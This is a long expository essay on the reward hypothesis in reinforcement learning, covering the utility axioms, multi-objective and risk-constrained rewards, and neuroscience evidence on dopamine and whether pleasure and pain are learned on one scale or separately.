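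Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, an event that comes before two different futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends only on the event. Suppose a woman values a day at the beach at 20 and a day at a museum at 10. If a train ride has a factor of 0.9, taking the train first reduces the difference from 10 to 9. The train ride must also reduce the difference between any other two outings by a tenth.

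When all five axioms hold, there is a utility u, a reward r and a discount factor γ such that

u(event, then future) = r(event) + γ(event) × u(future)

If the train ride has a reward of −2, the trip to the beach is worth −2 + 0.9 × 20 = 16 and the trip to the museum is worth 7. This is how reinforcement learning usually calculates value, except that here the discount can differ from one event to another.

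The first four axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and are enough to give every history a single number. The reward for an event can then be the amount by which it raises that number. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that a learner with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. So if someone's preferences violate only the fifth axiom, they can still be represented by a single reward that takes more of the past into account, but remembering more doesn't help if they violate any of the other four.

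### Why many drives can still make one reward

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) criticise the reward hypothesis but accept that having many drives doesn't refute it. A fixed rule can combine the drives into one number, as Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula does.

Vamplew and colleagues object that the "exchange rate" between the brain's common currency and its various drives changes with the situation. However, a fixed rule can take the person's current needs into account. Under the unchanged drive formula, the same drink was worth three times as much to the woman once she had eaten.

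They also argue that one signal couldn't combine pain with hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a reward can arrive at every moment. If a burn subtracts 10 points a minute from a cook's total reward and mild hunger subtracts 0.01, she maximises the total by pulling her hand off the stove now and having lunch later.

Their criticism of weighted sums is more successful. Suppose a woman can take a job that scores 10 for pay and 0 for free time, one that scores 0 for pay and 10 for free time, or one that scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third job always totals 4, while one of the other two totals at least 5. No choice of weights puts the balanced job first, although many people would choose it.

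If she multiplies the two scores instead, the balanced job ranks first with 16, and the others get 0. The limitation therefore applies to weighted sums, which Silver and colleagues mention in *Reward is enough*, but not to every way of combining scores into one number.

Multiplying makes learning more complicated. If pay and free time build up over a year, multiplying each day's figures and adding the results gives a different answer from multiplying the yearly totals. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley conclude that a learner with such a formula has to keep a running total for each objective and wait until the end for its reward, which slows learning. A learner can avoid the wait if each day's reward is the change in the product of the totals so far. If her totals are 3 for pay and 4 for free time, one more unit of pay raises the product from 12 to 16, so her reward is 4. But she still needs both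 totals, and Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley ask why a learner that has them shouldn't use them directly.

### Goals that need a memory

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, and found efficient algorithms for identifying such tasks. For example, suppose a man wants to eat meat at exactly one of his two daily meals and doesn't mind which. For meat at lunch only to be better than meat at both meals, the extra reward for meat at dinner must be negative. But then meat at dinner only is worse than no meat.

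In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) handles cases like this with several rewards, each of which must reach a minimum. Each meal with meat could score +1 on one reward and −1 on another. If the man requires a daily total of at least 1 on the first and at least −1 on the second, only the two plans he wants meet both minimums.

Miura also proves that one reward with a minimum is enough if no mixture of acceptable plans has the same average result as a mixture of unacceptable ones. The man's plans don't meet this condition. If he has meat only at lunch on half his days and only at dinner on the rest, he eats meat at half his lunches and half his dinners, just as he would if he had it at both meals on half his days and at neither on the rest. Enough rewards, though, can always separate acceptable from unacceptable plans if the plans involve no randomness and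 plans that lead to the same behaviour count as equally acceptable.

In practice, the man can remember what he ate for lunch. If the reward at dinner can depend on that, a single reward of 1 for making the opposite choice is enough. Bowling and colleagues trace this type of case to the fifth axiom and cite later work in which Abel and colleagues solved it by adding information to the state.

They treat some kinds of caution in the same way. Suppose a waiter gets a tip of either 0 or 1 by luck and can then take an extra job that pays 1. If he cares enough about a steady income, he should take the job only when he got no tip, so that he ends up with 1 in either case. He can learn this from a reward only if it takes the tip into account. Such examples show that a person's reward may have to depend on a lot of information, but they don't show that there must be more than one reward.

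### Limits on risk

A limit on risk is harder to turn into a reward. Hamidi and Deacon point out that an animal dies if its temperature or water level goes too far from normal, so they think a drive works more like a minimum standard to meet than a quantity to maximise. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget".

Suppose a woman can either forage, which gets her 10 units of food at a 4% risk of death, or stay at home, which gets her no food but carries no risk. She wants as much food as possible but won't accept a risk above 2%. If she forages with probability p, she can expect 10p units of food at a risk of 4p%. Her best plan is to forage with probability 0.5, the highest that keeps her within her limit, for an average of 5 units of food at a 2% risk.

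A weighted sum would charge a price λ (lambda) for each percentage point of risk:

10p − λ × 4p = p(10 − 4λ)

If λ is 2, the score is 2p, so she should always forage. If λ is 3, the score is −2p, so she should always stay at home. If λ is 2.5, the score is 0 however often she forages. Foraging half the time then ties with always foraging and always staying at home, but no value of λ makes it better than both.

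Other scalar rewards have the same problem. If foraging has expected reward A and staying at home has expected reward B, doing each half the time has an expected reward halfway between A and B, which can't be higher than both.

The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári works out the general mathematics in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Solving a problem with limits gives a penalty weight for each limit, and these weights can be used to build a single reward. But when the best plan involves chance, other plans score just as well on that reward, including some that break a limit or achieve too little. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays at random, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Only random play protects her if Bob changes his strategy, just as only the right mixture solves the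 original problem if the weights change.

The forager's preferences violate independence. She prefers staying at home to full-time foraging, because full-time foraging breaks her limit. Mixing each option equally with staying at home should preserve this preference, but it reverses it, because half-time foraging is within the limit and brings 5 units of food. Her preferences also violate continuity. She prefers half-time foraging to staying at home, and staying at home to full-time foraging, so a gamble between half-time and full-time foraging should be exactly as good as staying at home at some odds. But even a tiny chance of full-time foraging takes her total risk above 2%, so she finds every such gamble worse than staying at home. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both violations with their own example.

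### Whether people have such limits

Hamidi and Deacon argue from limits on the body to limits on probability, which are different. A scalar reward can represent a lethal body temperature by giving death a large negative value. If that value is −1,000, a 4% risk of death contributes −40 to the expected reward and a 2% risk contributes −20, and all the axioms hold. They are violated only if the forager keeps the probability of death itself under a fixed limit. The fact that animals die when they get too hot doesn't show that they limit risk in this way.

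The forager could also go out every second day. If her reward can depend on what she did yesterday, it might be +1 for foraging after a day at home, −5 for foraging two days in a row, and 0 for staying home. Alternating would then be the best plan. This reward reproduces the behaviour she wants, but someone had to work out the right pattern first, and a different risk would require a different pattern.

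She could even have a single objective function that favours the mixture, if it scores whole plans. Suppose the cost of a plan is 0.625 times the square of its risk in percentage points. Its score is then

10p − 0.625 × (4p)² = 10p − 10p²

Always foraging and always staying at home both score 0, while foraging half the time scores 2.5. She has to know the probabilities of the whole plan to calculate this function, so it isn't a reward in the sense of the theorem, which she could calculate for each outcome and then average.

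Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley make this distinction in general terms. One can combine the objectives in each outcome and then average the results, or average each objective and then combine the averages. Suppose the woman choosing a job tosses a coin between the well-paid job and the one with free time. Her average scores are 5 and 5, whose product is 25, which is better than the balanced job's 16. But whichever job she gets, the product is 0. Averaging first makes sense if she can switch jobs every year, and multiplying first makes sense if she has to keep the one she gets. Someone who receives only a reward that already combines the objectives can't average them first.

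So the reward hypothesis can fail even for someone with a single objective function. The forager has one score for the whole plan, but no step-by-step signal could add up to that score.

Strict priorities also violate continuity. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which someone compares options by one objective and looks at the next only to break ties. A mother with such an ordering would not accept any amount of money for even a tiny extra risk to her child. If she instead valued her child's life at £10 million, she would accept a one-in-a-billion risk for anything more than a penny. Many parents say that no money could compensate them for a risk to their child, but they also drive their children to the shops, so their priorities may be very unequal without being strict.

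Completeness is the axiom most open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals that a person can't compare. Suppose a woman is torn between becoming a nurse and a carpenter. If she found the two careers equally good, a slightly higher salary for nurses would decide it, so if she is still torn after the raise, she wasn't indifferent. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that one career is better for her but she doesn't yet know which.

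Hamidi and Deacon use evolution to argue against completeness, since it produces grass and grasshoppers without making either better than the other. This may be true of species, but a single grasshopper could still rank everything it might do. Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that a similar process of variation and selection occurs among patterns of activity within a single brain. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this, but a brain that generated ideas this way could still compare them on one scale.

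Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from how one pursues it. A person could have a goal that satisfies every axiom and pursue it badly. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test on people, just as Werbos's appeal to limited computing power made his theory hard to test.

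### Learning from several rewards at once

Even if one reward could express everything a person wants, her brain might learn better from several. Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate records make it easier to adapt when priorities change. Suppose a woman remembers that one café scored 5 for food and 2 for company, while another scored 1 and 5. The first has the higher total, 7 to 6. If she then becomes lonely and company counts double, she can work out that the second is now better, 11 to 9. If she had stored only the totals, she would have to visit both cafés again.

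In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues tested separate learning in a simulation. Their agents had to keep four internal levels, such as water and glucose, near a target of 5. The agents moved around a grid where each resource was most plentiful in a different place, and they could see only the squares next to them. Every level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at each step, so an agent that stayed near one resource would run low on the others.

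One type of agent had a single neural network, which learned from a single reward based on Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula. The other type had four smaller networks, each learning only from the reward for its own need. Each network estimated how good every possible move would be for its need. The agent then added up the four estimates for each move and usually took the move with the highest total. Both types had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and learned for 30,000 steps without a restart. The researchers tuned the settings for the single-reward agent and used the same settings for the four-network agent.

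The single-reward agent performed better when it spent more time moving at random at the start. The agent with four learners did at least as well with hardly any random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that its competing needs made it explore. When hunger determines the route, the network for thirst learns about places it would not have led the agent to. The four-learner agent also brought its levels to their targets sooner, while the single-reward agent overshot at first.

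The researchers ran 50 agents of each type and, from step 15,000 on, held the fourth level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The agents with four learners kept the other three levels steady, but in the single-reward agents those levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The drive formula may explain part of this result. With the exponents that Dulberg and colleagues used, an agent that closes a gap of 1 in one need gets a reward of 1 if its other needs are met. Once the fourth level is stuck 15 units above its target, closing the same gap lowers the single-reward agent's drive from √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 225.002, to 225, so its reward is about 0.002. The agent with four learners still gets a reward of 1. A single reward based on the fall in the sum of the squared gaps would also have stayed at 1. So the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having one reward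 from the effect of this formula.

In a later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and his co-authors ran simulations in a wider range of environments. Agents with separate learners again coped well with change, and they kept meeting their needs as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute these advantages to exploration and to more efficient use of the networks, and suggest that the same advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

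Mahajan and Seymour (2025) point out in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* that adding up separate estimates can also lead to mistakes. Suppose a man who likes two juices equally can turn left, where he can have either 7 units of apple juice or 3 of orange, or right, where he can have either 1 unit of apple juice or 9 of orange. If each unit is worth 0.5 to him, the best he can get is 3.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right. But a learner that counts only apple juice values left at 7 and right at 1, because it assumes that he will choose apple juice at the next step. An orange-juice learner values left at 3 and right at 9. At 0.5 per unit, the sum is 5 for both directions, so he has no reason to turn right. Each estimate is correct by itself, but the sum is too high because he can have only one of the juices. Mahajan and Seymour's own example produces the same figures.

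The learners could instead base their estimates on what the man does. But while he pursues orange juice, his estimate for apple juice would deteriorate, because he would keep passing it up. Mahajan and Seymour propose instead that the learner incur a penalty for departing from its usual behaviour. Separately learned values, combined by a suitable rule, then give the right answer for the combined reward. They tested this method in a simulated house with four rooms and three possible goals, where the goal that mattered changed every 1,000 attempts. It earned more reward than the alternatives they tried.

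Mahajan and Seymour still think that choosing an action ultimately requires a single number. Dulberg's agents also produced one by adding up their four estimates before every move. These simulations therefore test whether separate learning can work well when one body has to carry out the decision, but they don't test a mind that never combines its needs.

The simulations are also weak evidence about people. Dulberg and colleagues call their environment a "toy" world, and in the 2022 experiments all four needs had the same target and ran down at the same rate. Like Farrell and Toyoizumi's model, they show that separate learners could be useful, but not that the brain has them.

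A two-step choice, like the one between juices, could be a more direct test. People who simply add up separately learned values should turn left and right about equally often, while people who learned from a combined reward should prefer the right. Mahajan and Seymour note that several existing experiments have only one step, where the different learning rules make the same predictions.

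## Whether pain and pleasure are two ends of one scale

Most reinforcement learning programs treat punishment as negative reward, so the two are combined into one signal before any learning starts. Even Dulberg's agents, which learned about each need separately, used one number per need that could be positive or negative. If people learn this way, a slice of cake and a burnt hand produce the same kind of signal with opposite signs.

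### Pain without unpleasantness

"Pain" can mean a sensation, which has a location, a strength and a quality such as burning or stabbing. It can also mean the unpleasantness of that sensation, and only the unpleasantness could be the opposite of pleasure. In a rare condition called pain asymbolia, brain damage seems to remove the unpleasantness and leave the sensation. In 1928, Schilder and Stengel described the classic case, a woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones all over her body but hardly reacted when pricked, pinched or hit with something hard. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, doctors have reported about 30 cases.

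In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six patients who recognised pain but didn't pull away from it. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* quotes their observation that the patients "seemed incapable of learning appropriate escape or protective behaviors". This suggests that unpleasantness is the training signal and that people learn little self-protection from the sensation alone. But the patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, and five of them didn't react to verbal threats, so they may have lost a broader response to danger.

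The neurologist Norman Geschwind thought that damage to the insula, a region folded into the side of the brain, could disconnect the areas that sense pain from those that produce emotion. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* objects that the damage in Berthier's patients often extended beyond the insula, and that no later study had replicated the finding. The patient it describes had extensive damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides of the brain, but still responded emotionally to pain. But *Pain Perception and Modulation* reports that damage to the anterior cingulate cortex can make pain less distressing without affecting the sensation. So the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness seem to be separable, but it is unclear which regions produce the unpleasantness.

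An unpleasant sensation can be useful. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) models why people investigate an injury even though doing so hurts. For example, a runner might press her sore ankle to find out whether it has healed, because a moment of pain now could keep her from running on it too soon.

Suffering may not be the opposite of pleasure either. *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* argues that suffering includes both unpleasantness and a desire that draws a person's attention. Two headaches could be equally unpleasant, but the one that is harder to ignore would involve more suffering. If so, the unpleasantness and the desire each have their own intensity, and comparing suffering with pleasure requires a rule for combining them.

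### What a single total leaves out

*Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* (Liebenow, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits of the one-scale model, in which the learner calculates the usual reward prediction error from a single total for each outcome.

Suppose a woman swims in a cold lake. The swim gives her a pleasure of 5, and the cold gives her a pain of 5. The total is 0, the same as if she had stayed on the shore and felt nothing.

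This may be a fair measure of whether the swim was worth it. But, as with the two cafés, she can't use a stored total to predict what the next swim will be worth if one part changes, for instance if a borrowed wetsuit keeps out the cold. A total of 0 also gives her no reason to brace herself before she jumps in.

Liebenow and colleagues also object that a single scale treats good and bad experiences as if more of one meant less of the other. In nature the two can vary independently. A bramble, for example, has thorns whether or not its berries are ripe. This objection is weaker, because a one-scale learner can combine the pain of the thorns and the pleasure of the berries into one total without assuming anything about how often they occur together. But it loses the record of how much each contributed.

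### Two prediction errors

L. Paul Sands and Kenneth Kishida have proposed an alternative called valence-partitioned reinforcement learning, where "valence" means whether an outcome is good or bad. One system learns about good outcomes and treats bad ones as 0. The other learns about bad outcomes and treats good ones as 0. If P is the size of a good outcome and N is the size of a bad one, their prediction errors are

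δ⁺ = P + γ⁺V⁺(s′) − V⁺(s)

δ⁻ = N + γ⁻V⁻(s′) − V⁻(s)

V⁺ is the good that the learner expects from a state and V⁻ is the bad. A positive δ⁻ therefore means that things were worse than expected. Each system corrects its own estimate by a fraction of its own error, α⁺ or α⁻. When the learner needs an overall value, it subtracts one estimate from the other:

V(s) = V⁺(s) − V⁻(s)

Suppose the swimmer starts with both estimates at 0 and learns faster from pain, with α⁺ at 0.2 and α⁻ at 0.5. After one swim, V⁺ is 1 and V⁻ is 2.5, so the overall value of swimming is −1.5. She may never go back, even though the pleasure equalled the pain. If she kept swimming, both estimates would approach 5 and the overall value would approach 0. A one-scale learner who added the pleasure and pain of each swim together would value swimming at 0 throughout.

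If the two systems learn at the same rate and discount the future equally, this difference disappears. Subtracting the second error from the first then gives

δ⁺ − δ⁻ = (P − N) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the ordinary one-scale prediction error. The partitioned model's overall value would match a one-scale learner's, so no one could tell the two apart from choices that depend only on that value. If the partitioned model fits people's choices better, that may be because it allows different learning rates for good and bad outcomes, not because the brain stores them separately.

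Liebenow and colleagues give a biological argument for the separation. Dopamine neurons fire only about 4 times a second at rest. They can fire much faster when something is better than expected, but their rate can't fall below zero when something is worse. Missing out on a biscuit and breaking a leg might both silence them, which would make it hard for the rest of the brain to tell how bad the event was. However, the neurons could stay silent for longer after a worse event, and Liebenow and colleagues acknowledge that work by Bayer and colleagues may conflict with their argument. Even if the firing rate can't indicate how bad an event was, a different signal could carry that information and still feed into a single total.

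### Recordings of dopamine in patients

Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, tested the idea in three people who were having electrodes implanted to treat tremor. During surgery, a thin carbon fibre measured dopamine ten times a second in the caudate, part of the striatum, while the patients chose between symbols. Some symbols could win them a dollar or nothing, and others could lose them a dollar or nothing. The amounts changed towards the end of the task.

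The researchers first used the one-scale model to sort the outcomes into better and worse than expected. Dopamine levels differed between the two kinds of outcome when patients could win money, but not when they could lose it. When the researchers sorted the outcomes with the partitioned model, dopamine levels also differed for losses, and were lower after losses that were worse than expected. This difference appeared about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds after the outcome, later than the difference for gains, which appeared at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The partitioned model also fitted people's choices better, both for the patients and for 42 healthy adults who played the same game.

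The different timing suggests that gains and losses reach the caudate by different routes, but the evidence is weak because there were only three patients and several of the differences barely reached statistical significance. Dopamine was also lower when things went worse than expected, as a one-scale theory would predict. And because the study compared only better outcomes with worse ones, it doesn't show whether dopamine can signal how much worse a loss was.

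Kishida (2025) reports that the partitioned model also accounts better for signals in brain scans and predicts changes in how people feel. These results come from the group that developed the model.

*Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value* gives a reason for caution. Researchers played rats unpleasant white noise, and making it louder had little effect on dopamine. When the noise lasted 12 seconds instead of the expected 6, dopamine kept falling at the same rate until the noise stopped. If dopamine had been signalling a punishment prediction error, it should have changed more sharply after the sixth second. The recordings came from a different part of the striatum, so they don't directly contradict those from the patients.

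Larger studies in people may soon be possible. In *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) measured fast changes in dopamine inside the noses of healthy volunteers. They tested only rewards, but the method could also be used with losses.

### Gains and losses in the cortex

*Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors* (Gueguen, Lopez-Persem and colleagues, 2021) studied 20 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients learned which of two symbols was more likely to win a euro and which of two others was less likely to lose one. In each pair, the probabilities were 75% and 25%. They learned both equally well, choosing correctly 71.4% and 71.5% of the time, but took longer to decide when trying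 to avoid a loss.

On a single scale, missing a gain and suffering a loss can produce the same prediction error. A patient who expects to win 0.75 euros on average and gets nothing has an error of −0.75, and so does one who expects to lose 0.25 euros on average and loses one euro. A brain region that encoded prediction errors on this scale would become more active after an unexpected gain and less active after an unexpected loss.

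Gueguen and colleagues instead found that activity tended to increase after both unexpected gains and unexpected losses. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to the gains, while the anterior insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to the losses. Other brain areas could therefore distinguish a missed gain from a loss by comparing activity in these regions.

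The separation was only partial, because the regions that favoured losses also responded to gains. As the patients learned to avoid losses, losses became rarer than gains, and the brain may respond more to rare events of any kind. But an earlier study using the same task found that damage to the anterior insula specifically impaired learning from punishment, which rarity doesn't explain. The electrodes didn't reach the striatum, so this study can't show whether the two kinds of error are separate there too.

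One learning rule explained the patients' choices about equally well in both conditions. The brain could therefore use the same rule for gains and losses but carry it out in partly different places.

Drugs that act on dopamine and serotonin also affect learning from reward and learning from punishment differently. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 107 studies of healthy volunteers. Raising dopamine improved learning from reward by about a quarter of a standard deviation but had no clear effect on learning from punishment. Raising serotonin improved learning from punishment by about a third of a standard deviation but had no clear effect on learning from reward. Both effects are modest, and the dopamine result depended on how the researchers classified low doses, which can have the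 opposite effect to high ones.

*An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* points out that if dopamine and serotonin merely mirrored each other, one of them would be redundant. It is therefore too simple to call dopamine the chemical of pleasure and serotonin the chemical of pain.

### Chocolate and chilli

The best evidence for a shared scale comes from *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain* (2024). Lee, Lee and colleagues scanned 58 people while a tube delivered either liquid chocolate or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, into their mouths. The volunteers continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Activity patterns in seven of the 48 brain regions examined predicted the ratings for both pleasure and pain.

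Within those seven regions, the researchers looked for two signals. One was valence, which would be, say, +5 for very pleasant chocolate and −5 for very unpleasant capsaicin. The other was intensity, which would be 5 for both. They found patterns that predicted each signal, mostly in different parts of the same regions, and these patterns also predicted both signals in a second group of 62 people. So the brain seems to represent how good or bad an experience is in a way that applies to both chocolate and pain.

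The predictions were weak. In the first group, the average correlation between predicted and actual valence was 0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in a person's ratings. The correlation for intensity was 0.25. The study also couldn't detect mixed feelings, because volunteers received only one of the two substances in each scan and rated the experience as either pleasant or unpleasant. The result supports a common scale for feelings, but the study didn't test whether people learn from one prediction error or two.

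### How punishment affects learning from reward

*Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* (Carvalheiro, Queirazza and colleagues, 2026) found that people learned better from wins on some choices when they could lose money on others. This shouldn't happen if pleasure and pain train completely separate systems. In the experiment, 102 people learned about pairs of symbols in blocks that contained only wins, only losses, or both. No pair offered both wins and losses. Brain scans of another 26 people showed that reward prediction errors produced stronger signals in the caudate when losses were also present.

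A single scale with a shifting zero point could explain part of this. If recent losses lower a person's reference point from 0 to −0.5, a win of 1 counts as 1.5. By the same logic, recent wins should raise the reference point and make people learn more from losses, but Carvalheiro and colleagues found no such effect. They suggest other explanations, such as punishment making people more alert, or lowering the background level of dopamine so that the burst after a win stands out more.

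Punishment can also make learning from reward worse. In the experiments in *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people chose between characters from ancient Chinese oracle bones. With one pair, A and B, people could win money, and one character was more likely to win it. With another pair, B and C, they could be punished with either a loss of money or physical pain, and B was the safer choice.

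People were worse at choosing between A and B than between the characters in a comparison pair. One character in the comparison pair also appeared in a punishment pair, but both options in that punishment pair were equally risky, so there was nothing to learn. B's history of reward, however, didn't make people worse at avoiding punishment.

In the first experiment, A was the better choice for winning money, and B sometimes led to punishment. People did worse, even though marking B down for the punishment should have made A easier to choose. In the second experiment, B was the better choice in both pairs, and people still did worse. In the model that best explained the results, learning from reward stayed intact, but the history of punishment interfered when people made a choice. The researchers think this history made people explore more, so they picked the less rewarding option more often.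 A drug that blocks some dopamine receptors removed the effect.

The two studies are compatible, since punishment impaired learning when it involved one of the symbols a person was choosing between and improved it when it came from other symbols. In both studies, punishment affected learning from reward, but reward did not affect learning from punishment. This would be unexpected if people simply added rewards and punishments together, or if two fully independent systems handled them.

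### Mixed feelings

Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013), in *Levels of Valence*, cite studies by Larsen, Schimmack and others as growing evidence that people can feel good and bad at the same time. One of their examples is a woman who likes how her high heels look while they hurt her feet. They describe three ways this can happen. A single kind of judgement can give conflicting results, as when a photograph of charity work shows both an injustice and someone helping. Two kinds of judgement can conflict, as when a dieter enjoys a cake that will set back his diet. Finally, a person's learned reaction to something can conflict with a rule she has been taught about it.

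Shuman and colleagues propose that people have several "micro-valences", each of which can be positive or negative. They discuss five: how pleasant something is, whether it helps a person reach her goals, whether it makes her feel powerful, whether it fits her idea of herself, and whether it is morally good. These combine into one "macro-valence", which she uses to make choices.

Suppose someone at work has to choose between reading Facebook, which is pleasant but doesn't help him reach his goals, and proofreading an article, which is unpleasant but does. If Facebook scores 4 for pleasantness and −3 for his goals, and proofreading scores −2 and 5, then with equal weights the totals are 1 and 3, so he proofreads. He can still feel bored, because the separate scores remain after they are added. Shuman and colleagues don't specify how the scores combine, but suggest the rule may depend on the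 person's current goals.

Mixed feelings are hard to reconcile with the view that people experience only a total. But pleasure and pain could still lie on one scale. A dieter could place the taste of a food at +4 and the guilt about eating it at −3, and feel both. Mixed feelings also don't divide neatly into one pleasure system and one pain system. If Shuman and colleagues are right, there are at least five things to keep track of, and each can be good or bad.

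### What separate signals could be for

*On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025) examines why evolution might have kept pain and pleasure separate. Its simulated agents moved around a grid, and some had two learners. One learner based the value of a place on the best thing that could come next, and the other on the worst.

Suppose a path forks, with berries worth 8 on the left and a wasps' nest worth −6 on the right. The first learner values the fork at 8, its best outcome, and the second values it at −6, its worst. If the berries disappear, the first learner's estimate falls to 0, but the second's stays at −6. With only the first learner, neither estimate of the fork would reflect the wasps.

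Agents with two learners did better than agents with one when the environment kept changing. They could raise one estimate and lower the other without interference, and a mechanism resembling mood shifted control between the learners. The partitioned model combines separate records of pleasure and pain with different rules for looking ahead. The simulation separates these features, because an agent could keep separate records without using different rules. So the advantage may come from considering the worst case rather than from keeping separate records.

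Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, suggest another purpose for learning about punishment separately. A learner with a single total can make up for early losses with later gains, but an animal that dies early never gets those gains. They therefore give their agents two learning systems. One learns the combined value of rewards and punishments for each action. The other, a fear system, learns only how much punishment to expect in each place and pushes the agent to withdraw. A weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much fear counts in the final decision.

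In one simulation, a maze offered a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right, but the path to the larger reward crossed painful squares with a penalty of at least 0.5. Because later rewards counted for less, the right side was only slightly better overall. An agent without the fear system went to each side about equally often. As the weight on fear increased, agents explored the right side less and so learned less about the larger reward.

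Fear therefore made the agents safer but less efficient. In another maze, a constant ω of 0.5 reduced the total pain, but the agent needed more steps to find its goal. At 0.9, the agent was so cautious that it did badly on both measures. Mahajan and colleagues' solution was to let ω depend on how unpredictable the world had recently been. If e is a running average of the size of the prediction errors, then with their settings

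new e = 0.4 × old e + 0.6 × |δ|

ω = 6.5 × e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose an agent knows its surroundings well and e is 0.02, so ω is 0.13 and fear has little influence. If the agent then steps on a square that hurts unexpectedly, with a δ of −0.1, e rises to 0.068 and ω to about 0.44. The agent becomes cautious until it knows what to expect again. Agents that adjusted ω in this way were almost as safe as those with ω fixed at 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps.

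Mahajan and colleagues also tested 28 people in virtual reality, who had to decide whether to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back. The wrong choice was more likely to bring real pain. For two of the four cues, pain at first followed half the time, whatever people did. Halfway through, the right action began to prevent it 80% of the time. A model in which the influence of fear changed with uncertainty fit people's choices and reaction times. But the only outcomes were pain and no pain, so the experiment didn't test whether people learn about reward separately.

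Their model also does not fully separate pain from pleasure. Pain both lowers the combined value of an action and trains the fear memory, so the agent has one learner that puts pain and pleasure on a single scale and a second that is purely negative.

### Separate learning and joint choice

Many of these results fit a compromise in which people learn about good and bad outcomes at least partly separately and combine them when they choose. The partitioned model combines them by subtraction, while Shuman and colleagues use an overall valence. This compromise would explain why Gueguen and colleagues found partly separate prediction errors in the cortex while Lee and colleagues found a shared signal for how good or bad an experience feels. It also fits Lin's finding that a history of punishment interfered with choosing but left learning from reward intact.

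Carvalheiro's results show that the separation can't be complete, because losses changed how much people learned from wins. There is also evidence that the brain combines pleasure and pain before any choice. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* reports that dopamine neurons in mice combine information about reward and punishment as soon as a smell predicts them. If those neurons also send the learning signal, at least one part of the brain learns from a combined value.

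The compromise is hard to test because its supporters can attribute any separation to learning and any overlap to choice. The swimmer's wetsuit wouldn't settle the matter either, because she might remember that the water was cold and work out the value of the next swim from that memory, even if her reward system had stored only a total. A better test would measure people's prediction errors before they had to choose anything, using outcomes with the same total but different parts, such as a pleasure of 5 with a pain of 5 versus a pleasure of 1 with a pain of 1.

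If the two kinds of learning are separate, a person has at least two loss functions, one for errors about good outcomes and one for errors about bad ones. She could still make choices by combining pain and pleasure into a single total, but the total might not weigh them the same way every time. In Mahajan's model, an agent that has just been surprised gives pain more weight than it did a moment earlier, although neither the pain nor the reward has changed.

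## Whether the brain sends one prediction error or several

If one signal trains the whole brain, it has to carry the same information to many brain regions. Dopamine is the best candidate. Fairly few midbrain neurons release it, and their fibres spread widely through the striatum and the frontal cortex. The firing of many of these neurons also behaves much like the reward prediction error δ.

### How dopamine came to look like a single teaching signal

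The idea that learning depends on surprise is older than the recordings. The psychologist Leon Kamin discovered an effect in rats called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. An experimenter then repeatedly plays a sound whenever the light comes on, and the food follows as before. The rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food always follows it. If the food is worth 10 and the rat already expects 10 because of the light, the prediction error is 10 − 10 = 0, which leaves no error to drive learning about the sound.

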